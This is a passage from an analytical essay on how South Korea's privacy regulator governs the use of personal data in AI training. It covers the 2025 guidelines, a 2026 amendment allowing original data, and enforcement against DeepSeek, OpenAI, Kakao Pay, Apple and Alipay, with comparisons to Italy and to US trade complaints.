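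The guidelines of 6 August 2025 filled the gap on customers' data. Shin & Kim's *PIPC Issues Guidelines on the Processing of Personal Information for the Development* (2025) sets out the options. If training falls within the purpose for which the company collected the data, the original consent, contract or legitimate interest still applies. If it does not, the company has three options:

- It can rely on "additional use", if it can show a connection between training and the original purpose.
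- It can pseudonymise or anonymise the data. Anonymised data no longer allows anyone to identify the person.
- It can find a separate legal basis for the new purpose, such as fresh consent.

These options apply both to prompts and to older company records. Prompts are often closer to the purpose of improving an AI service, but they can contain other people's data. A user who asks for advice about a friend's illness may have agreed to the service's terms, but the friend has not. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing in AI* (2025) notes that the guidelines recommend tools that detect and block personal data in prompts and answers. These tools would help the friend, but they would also make the service less useful to someone who needs the advice.

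A few months before these guidelines appeared, the PIPC found that DeepSeek gave users no way to opt out of training on their prompts. Under Ko's successor, the PIPC published a guide for the public that answers eight common questions, including whether a service trains on users' prompts, Digital Today reported.

### A travel agency's chatbot

An invented example shows how the rules fit together. A Korean travel agency trains a model on public posts, fine-tunes it on customer chats, and then connects it to the company's documents.

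The agency relies on legitimate interest for the public posts. It defines the purpose as answering questions about trips, collects only travel posts, skips pages that forbid scraping, and removes names and phone numbers. This probably passes the test for most posts, but it is less certain for one in which someone describes a companion's heart attack on holiday. The companion did not publish the post and could hardly have expected a model to learn from it, and health data normally requires separate consent. The PIPC recommends removing or de-identifying sensitive data before training, but any automatic filter will miss some of it, and it is unclear how much the law would allow.

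Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Customers wrote the chats to book or change trips. If the agency told them from the start that it would use chats to improve this service, the original legal basis may be enough. Otherwise, it can argue that improving its booking assistant is closely connected to handling bookings. That argument is much weaker if the agency sells the model to hotels.

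The agency could instead pseudonymise the chats and rely on PIPA's provision for scientific research. But it is debatable whether tuning a commercial chatbot counts as research, and free text is hard to pseudonymise. For example, a customer who mentions being the only dentist on a small island can be identified without a name.

In document retrieval, the system searches the agency's files when a customer asks a question and gives the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Looking up a customer's own booking is part of the contract. The main danger is that the system retrieves someone else's itinerary and repeats it word for word, so the system should check what the customer is allowed to see before it searches. If the model runs on another company's servers abroad, the agency also has to settle who is responsible for what and comply with the rules on overseas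 transfers.

The difference matters again when a customer asks the agency to delete their data. Deleting a file removes it from future searches, but a model fine-tuned on the customer's chats may retain parts of them. The PIPC's 2024 guideline discusses machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. Since companies can choose among the safeguards, it is unclear whether the customer could insist on unlearning.

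### The exception for original data

Pseudonymisation does not work well for some kinds of AI. 방 explains that a self-driving system has to learn from people's posture, small movements and position relative to cars and other objects. Blurring can remove some of this information. Companies have long complained that they cannot get adequate performance from pseudonymised video, voice and images, according to Shin & Kim.

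While Ko was chair, the PIPC proposed in its plan for 2025 that PIPA allow the use of original data, with the PIPC's approval, where pseudonymised data was not enough. Shin & Kim reports that the plan also aimed to widen the legal basis for AI development, drawing on developers' legitimate interests and the public interest.

Lawmakers from both main parties introduced bills in early 2025, and the National Assembly passed a combined version on 20 August 2026, ten months after Ko had left office. It takes effect on 9 March 2027. A company will be able to reuse lawfully collected data in its original form to develop or improve AI if it meets four conditions:

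- Anonymising or pseudonymising the data would make it difficult to develop the technology.
- The company has the required safeguards, such as a secure processing environment.
- The project serves the public interest, protects the people concerned or others, or promotes social benefit.
- The risk of unjustified harm to people's interests is manifestly low.

The PIPC's English summary joins two of the conditions with "or", but *NATIONAL ASSEMBLY PASSES PIPA AMENDMENT* (2026), an account of the new articles by the law firm BKL, treats all the conditions as necessary.

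The PIPC must approve each project and decide which provisions of PIPA to set aside. These can include the limits on sensitive data and on sending data abroad for processing. It must then publish the applicant's name, the main points it reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment. It must halt the processing if the company breaks the conditions or fails to begin within six months without good reason. The exception does not authorise collecting new data or passing data to others, so it is of little use to a developer who wants to scrape the web. It would be more useful for the travel agency's chats, if the agency could show a social benefit.

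On 23 November 2026, the PIPC published a draft decree with further details. 박진영 (2026) reported in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* that companies would have to name a responsible person and destroy the data once they no longer need it. For high-risk technology, they would also have to assess the dangers beforehand and strictly control access. Destroying the dataset is a sensible precaution, but it does not erase any data the model has memorised.

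In August 2026, the PIPC consulted on a wider reform that is separate from this exception. It asked how to change a system that still relies heavily on consent (PIPC, 2026). It argued that people get too many consent requests to read them properly, and that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user, might need new consent whenever they connect to another service. The PIPC intends to announce its reform plan by the end of 2026.

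### The dispute over consent and public benefit

Korean civil society groups want the rights of affected people to come first in AI policy. In its invitation to a November 2026 forum, *폭주하는 AI를 멈춰라* ("Stop the runaway AI"), the Digital Justice Network (2026) opposed letting industry and policy interests alone decide the direction of AI. This demand is general and does not address the exception. KLRI, which favours an exception with detailed safeguards, sets out the specific objections, and lawyers have added others.

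One objection is that the exception replaces a person's consent with a decision by the PIPC. KLRI records the concern that this restricts the constitutional right to information self-determination too much, especially since companies can already use pseudonymised data. The law requires companies to disclose the use in their privacy policies, but the PIPC itself wrote in its consultation that people have a limited understanding of these policies. Disclosure there is therefore a weak substitute for asking for consent.

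Consent can also be missing from the start. 권 (2026), a patent attorney, points out in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* that patients, pedestrians and people on the other end of a phone call never applied to join a regulatory sandbox. In one project approved in May 2026, a hospital system records severely injured patients, many of them unconscious, and asks for their consent afterwards. The public benefit is clear here, and asking beforehand is often impossible. Skipping consent would be much harder to justify for customers a company could email.

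Critics also doubt that "public interest" and "social benefit" are firm limits. BKL advises applicants to explain their technology's value in terms such as user protection, accessibility or reduced social costs. A capable lawyer could describe almost any product this way, including the travel chatbot. The requirement that the risk be manifestly low is probably a better limit, because the PIPC can check it against the data and the safeguards.

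Another worry is that the party that benefits applies the test. Under legitimate interest, the developer does weigh its own profit against other people's rights, and nobody else has to check the result before training starts. Under the exception, the PIPC decides, which leads Min (2026), in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, to ask who supervises the supervisor. The PIPC has no commercial stake in a project, but, as in a prior adequacy review, the people concerned have no obvious role in the procedure. Publishing the decisions at least lets outsiders criticise them.

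Industry has reasons to want a broader exception. Developers have said that their greatest difficulty is the lack of a clear legal basis other than consent. KLRI expects most companies to struggle to prove that pseudonymised data would be inadequate, and notes that the public-benefit requirement could make the exception much less useful. Companies may also fear that published decisions will reveal their plans. Singapore's law goes further in one respect. It lets companies use personal data without consent to improve their own products, but only if anonymised or pseudonymised data would not achieve the same aim.

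The PIPC defends the new law partly by responding to both sides. In *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), the PIPC argues that sandbox approvals are only temporary and that exemptions in laws promoting particular industries did not protect privacy well enough. Putting the exception in PIPA gives companies a lasting way to use personal data and keeps the privacy regulator in charge. To reduce the burden on companies, the PIPC will also simplify its review of projects that closely resemble earlier ones.

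This is a reasonable argument for putting the exception in PIPA rather than elsewhere, but it is not evidence of how often AI developers need original data. The complaint about poor performance comes from the companies that want access. The PIPC could test this complaint by asking an applicant to train one small model on original data in a secure facility and another on pseudonymised data, and then comparing the results. If the difference is slight, the first condition is not met.

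Such checks take time and expertise. KLRI considers more reviewers and a dedicated organisation for later supervision essential, because staff must analyse the technology and its safeguards before the full commission decides each case. If applications arrive faster than the PIPC can study them, it will be tempted to use the simplified procedure widely. But two projects using the same model can carry very different risks, for instance if one trains on street video and the other on hospital recordings.

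## DeepSeek and other foreign AI services under Korean law

The PIPC's rules on AI training apply to foreign developers too, but the commission cannot send inspectors to a data centre in China to check compliance. The most prominent case during Ko's term was DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose chatbot spread around the world in January 2025. DeepSeek had no representative in Korea when the PIPC first wrote to it. By the end of April, it had withdrawn its app from the Korean app stores, changed several of its practices and restored the app.

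### How PIPA reaches a company abroad

PIPA applies to any company that serves people in Korea, or whose data processing affects them, even if it has no Korean office. Because it can be hard to get a response from a company abroad, larger foreign services must name a domestic representative, a person or company in Korea that handles complaints and gives the PIPC the documents it requests.

Companies that have a representative may still leave enquiries unanswered. In 2026 the PIPC checked companies whose privacy policies it had rated poorly the year before. According to the news site NewsTomato, the representatives of OpenAI and Nike referred callers to an email address, but nobody answered the emails. The PIPC recommended that both companies supervise their representatives more closely.

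A company needs a separate legal basis to send personal data abroad, and must disclose the transfer. The PIPC (2025) distinguishes contractors from recipients that take on their own responsibility for the data. If a Korean shop pays a Singapore firm to store its backups, the firm is a contractor, and the shop must say so in its privacy policy. If the firm uses the data to build a product, it takes on its own responsibility, and the shop needs a legal basis such as separate consent. Without this distinction, a company could avoid seeking consent by calling every recipient a contractor.

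The PIPC had enforced these rules against a Chinese service before DeepSeek arrived. In July 2024 it fined the shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won for passing Korean customers' details to sellers abroad without telling the customers, according to *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### OpenAI's late report and Alipay's scoring model

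In March 2023 a software bug exposed the details of some ChatGPT subscribers, including 687 people in Korea, to other users. That July the PIPC imposed its first penalty on OpenAI, a fine of 3.6 million won (less than 3,000 US dollars). The fine was for failing to report the leak within 24 hours of learning about it, not for the leak itself. It showed that the PIPC would apply a Korean deadline to an American AI company, but it was too small to be much of a deterrent.

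The decision of 22 January 2025 on Kakao Pay, Apple and Alipay went much further. Apple wanted to know whether customers of its App Store were likely to have enough money to cover their purchases. Alipay, a Chinese payment company, calculated a score for this from data supplied by Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app. The PIPC described two stages:

1. Between April and July 2018, Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on about 16 million users three times to help it build the scoring model. The data included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and counts of recent payments.
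2. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day so that Alipay could calculate the scores. About 40 million people were affected, including Android users, for whom a score about App Store purchases had little use.

Kakao Pay had not obtained proper consent, and Apple had not told users that Alipay was processing their data. The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won, or about 150 won per user, and Apple 2.4 billion won. It ordered Alipay to destroy the model but did not fine it. In June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to the sanctions, Edaily reported.

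The order to destroy the model matters most for AI. If Alipay had been told to delete only the customer records, it could have kept what the model had learned from them. IAPP's article treats the order as a precedent for AI developers and notes that European authorities had so far concentrated on the underlying data. But a payment score has one narrow use, and Alipay built it on data it should not have had. A large language model learns from a huge number of sources, so destroying it over a small unlawful share would be far harsher. The recommendations to DeepSeek three months later did not include destroying a model, even though DeepSeek had trained on users' prompts without letting them refuse.

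### From the launch to the suspension

DeepSeek entered the Korean market on 15 January 2025. By 7 February the PIPC had sent questions to DeepSeek's headquarters in China and was seeking its cooperation through diplomatic channels, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*. The date of DeepSeek's first reply is unclear, but it must have come by the evening of 15 February, because the company had agreed to suspend downloads by then.

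The PIPC had found that DeepSeek was passing user data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It expected bringing the service into line with PIPA to take a long time, so it recommended a suspension in the meantime. DeepSeek accepted, and its app became unavailable in Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February. According to the PIPC, as quoted by Fortune (2025), the company acknowledged that its consideration of Korean privacy law had been "somewhat lacking".

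The suspension was neither a ban nor a government order, though some reports described it that way. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. The PIPC advised these users not to enter personal information. The suspension therefore slowed the service's growth but did not stop the data flows that had caused the concern. DeepSeek kept sending prompts to a ByteDance affiliate until 10 April.

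Telangana Today's *South Korea suspends local service of Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025) reported that several ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on their own computers. Governments that imposed such bans, including Australia, Taiwan and Japan, worried mainly that Chinese intelligence services could obtain data and that security was weak. The PIPC examined whether DeepSeek had told users what it did with their data and had a legal basis for it. The PIPC has not published any finding that the Chinese state accessed the data.

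Ko's public remarks during these weeks were fairly conciliatory. At a parliamentary hearing, Ko said that DeepSeek had responded promptly and cooperatively but stressed that the problems were serious (Christakis and Raj, *DeepSeek One Year Later*, 2026). On 27 March Ko told reporters that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*, 2025). Ko could not yet say when downloads would resume.

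Ko also supported the use of open-source AI models, which is compatible with acting against DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek lets anyone download and run its models. A Korean company that runs one on its own servers sends no prompts to DeepSeek, as IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* points out. The company must then meet PIPA's requirements itself, and running the model locally does not settle whether DeepSeek trained it lawfully.

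### The findings of 24 April

The PIPC published the results of its preliminary fact-finding review on 24 April. By then DeepSeek had dealt with several of the problems, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported.

| What the PIPC found | What DeepSeek said or did |
|---|---|
| It sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without consent or disclosure | Gave the PIPC documents on the transfers, and later named the recipients in its privacy policy |
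| It sent the full text of prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance affiliate | Said this served security and the user interface; stopped on 10 April |
| It trained on prompts without offering an opt-out or explaining the use properly | Added an opt-out on 17 March |
| Its privacy policy was only in Chinese and English, and omitted how it destroyed data, its safety measures and its privacy officer's contact details | Submitted a revised policy on 28 March |
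| It did not check whether users were under 14 | Added an age check |
| Its policy said that it collected keystroke patterns and rhythms | Said it had never collected them and had written the clause while still designing the service; removed it |

The keystroke clause drew a lot of criticism, but if DeepSeek's explanation is true, it was a false statement in a policy rather than secret surveillance. The transfer of prompts was more serious. A contractor may need to know the user's device, network and app version to detect an attack or fix a slow page, but it doesn't need to read a question about the user's divorce. The PIPC therefore rejected DeepSeek's explanation for the transfer and said there was no need to send entire prompts.

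Nam Seok, who led the PIPC's investigations, said that ChatGPT and other services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had neither informed users nor obtained permission. On this account, the violation did not depend on the data going to China, and DeepSeek could have committed the same breach by sending it only to the United States.

The PIPC issued corrective recommendations for clear violations and "improvement recommendations" where a violation was less clear but a change was still necessary, Asia Business Daily reported. Under the corrective recommendations, DeepSeek had to establish a legal basis for overseas transfers, immediately delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, and publish a Korean privacy policy. In the improvement recommendations, the PIPC asked it to delete children's data, strengthen security, name a proper domestic representative, and follow existing guidance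 on protecting personal data in AI training.

DeepSeek had ten days to accept the corrective recommendations and 60 days to report on what it had done. If it accepted them, the recommendations would bind it like an order. If it refused, the PIPC might open a formal investigation, according to *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025).

### How far DeepSeek complied

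Downloads resumed on 28 April. DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy with a section on Korean law, named three recipients of data in China and one in the United States, and said users could refuse the transfers. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that DeepSeek had "partially accepted" the recommendations, while Christakis and Raj write that it accepted them.

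The two accounts probably describe different things. The newspaper lists publicly visible changes to the app and the policy, and quotes an official who could not yet confirm that the transferred prompts had been deleted. It does not name any recommendation that DeepSeek rejected. Most likely, DeepSeek accepted the corrective recommendations but had not yet shown that it had carried them all out.

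Korea JoongAng Daily and Asia Business Daily both report that the PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks. The PIPC also met the Chinese government on 28 May 2025 to call for safe management of personal data, according to its *Latest Photo News*.

In November 2025, a month after Ko left office, the PIPC issued a finding that covered DeepSeek's voluntary suspension and its corrective measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded. The finding is weaker evidence than a detailed inspection report, because the PIPC issued it during the final round of a government competition for good administration, in which agencies enter their successes.

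In December 2025, the PIPC said that organisations had carried out, or submitted plans to carry out, 103 of the 108 corrective measures due in the first half of the year. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) gives Meta, insurers and universities as examples but does not mention DeepSeek, and the figures alone do not show whether DeepSeek was among these organisations.

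Deletion is the hardest part to check. Volcano Engine is a separate company in China, where the PIPC cannot search its servers. DeepSeek can supply deletion logs and a written confirmation, but a log showing that someone deleted one copy does not rule out others. Deletion also would not undo any training already done on the prompts, and the opt-out likewise helps mainly with future training.

DeepSeek was also among the companies in the 2026 check that found problems at OpenAI and Nike. When Korean users asked about their privacy rights, it replied in Chinese. On 9 September 2026 the PIPC recommended that it handle such requests properly, NewsTomato reported. This is a much smaller problem than sending prompts to another company without consent, but a user who cannot read the reply may be unable to exercise a right described in the Korean privacy policy.

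### Why DeepSeek treated Italy differently

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian stores, and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The website still worked in Italy, and so did the app for people who had already registered. On 30 January the Garante prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, and the ban was still in force a year later.

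The Garante acted faster and more severely than the PIPC, but DeepSeek had refused to cooperate before the Garante's ban, so the ban cannot explain the refusal. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference between Korea and Europe to three factors: how much enforcement power the regulator had over DeepSeek, whether the law gave the regulator someone to hold accountable, and how much DeepSeek wanted the market.

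The PIPC had a record of large fines against foreign companies, and a week after DeepSeek's launch it ordered another Chinese company to destroy a model. But the Garante had also acted forcefully, temporarily banning ChatGPT in 2023 and fining OpenAI 15 million euros in December 2024. A fine based on turnover is also a fairly weak threat to a new chatbot that most people use for free. Losing new Korean users was probably the more immediate threat, so the third factor is more persuasive than the first.

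The rule requiring a local representative explains little by itself about DeepSeek's cooperation. The GDPR has a similar rule, yet DeepSeek did not name an EU representative until late May 2025. In Korea, it named one only after the PIPC had contacted its headquarters directly, and the PIPC still asked for a proper representative in April. The appointment looks more like a result of cooperation than its cause, though it may have made later exchanges easier.

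The main evidence that DeepSeek valued the Korean market is the company's own message, as Ko reported it. A company negotiating with a regulator has an obvious reason to say that the regulator's market is important. The EU is also much larger than Korea, so DeepSeek would have had to see something in Korea other than the number of possible customers.

I think a plausible further reason is that complying was easier in Korea than in Europe. The PIPC gave DeepSeek a list of changes that would let it return while still processing data in China. In Europe, DeepSeek faced enquiries from more than a dozen countries, and in May 2025 Berlin's authority demanded that it stop unlawful data transfers to China, bring them into line with the GDPR or withdraw its apps. DeepSeek could hardly stop the transfers without moving much of its service out of China. It did not comply, and Apple and Google did not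 remove the app in Germany when the authority asked them to.

A DeepSeek privacy policy dated 14 February 2025 already contained a section for European users, which makes the contrast between Korea and Europe less sharp. This suggests that the company was willing to change documents in both places, but made larger changes where a single regulator told it what would be enough.

The DeepSeek case is consistent with Ko's argument for cooperative regulation, but one company in one country is not enough to show that cooperation generally works better than a ban. DeepSeek also negotiated with the PIPC after Italy had banned its service, and that ban may have contributed to the Korean result. A good test would compare how several foreign services respond to similar demands from regulators that use different methods.

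Korea's formal leverage has since increased. The maximum fine of 10% of turnover introduced in September 2026 also applies to a company that blatantly disregards a corrective order, according to CyberEyeQ's *South Korea PIPA Takes Effect* (2026). An accepted recommendation counts as an order, so a foreign company that accepts one and then does nothing now risks a larger fine. This may also make foreign companies more hesitant to accept recommendations.

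### The American complaint about trade

US companies and officials have complained that Korean data rules are non-tariff barriers, which hinder foreign competitors much as tariffs do. Ko addressed this complaint in March 2025, at the same briefing as the remarks on DeepSeek. In January 2026, American investors in Coupang, an online retailer that had suffered a huge data breach in Korea, asked the US Trade Representative to act under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. ChosunBiz's *Kakao Pay and Apple fined 8.3 billion won for sharing user data* (2025) covers the January 2025 decision.

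The complaint has some merit even if the PIPC treats every company alike, because the same rule tends to cost foreign companies more. Naver can keep its users' data in Korea and avoid most of the rules on overseas transfers. An American company with servers in Oregon has to find a legal basis for the transfer and disclose it, or pay for servers in Korea.

Korean officials reply that the law applies equally to domestic and foreign companies. The PIPC's decisions reasonably support this. In the case cited in the investors' file, the Korean company paid about two and a half times as much as Apple. The PIPC's largest fine under Ko went to SK Telecom, and in July 2026 it fined TikTok 10.3 billion won for collecting data on users' behaviour in other apps and websites without a lawful basis, according to The Korea Times' *TikTok fined $7 mil. for unlawful collection of user data for ads* (2026).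 These cases don't rule out bias, because fines also depend on revenue and the seriousness of the breach. Ruling it out would require comparing Korean and American companies that had committed similar violations.

The transfer rules impose unequal costs even when they are applied equally, and those costs are justified only if the rules protect people. The Kakao Pay case shows what the rules are for, since 40 million people had no idea that a company abroad was receiving their data every day. But the rules would achieve less if companies met them mainly by adding another consent box that nobody reads. In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, South Korea committed to making cross-border transfers of data, including personal data, easier. It can do that and still protect people if it keeps the duty to disclose and accepts safeguards other than consent.
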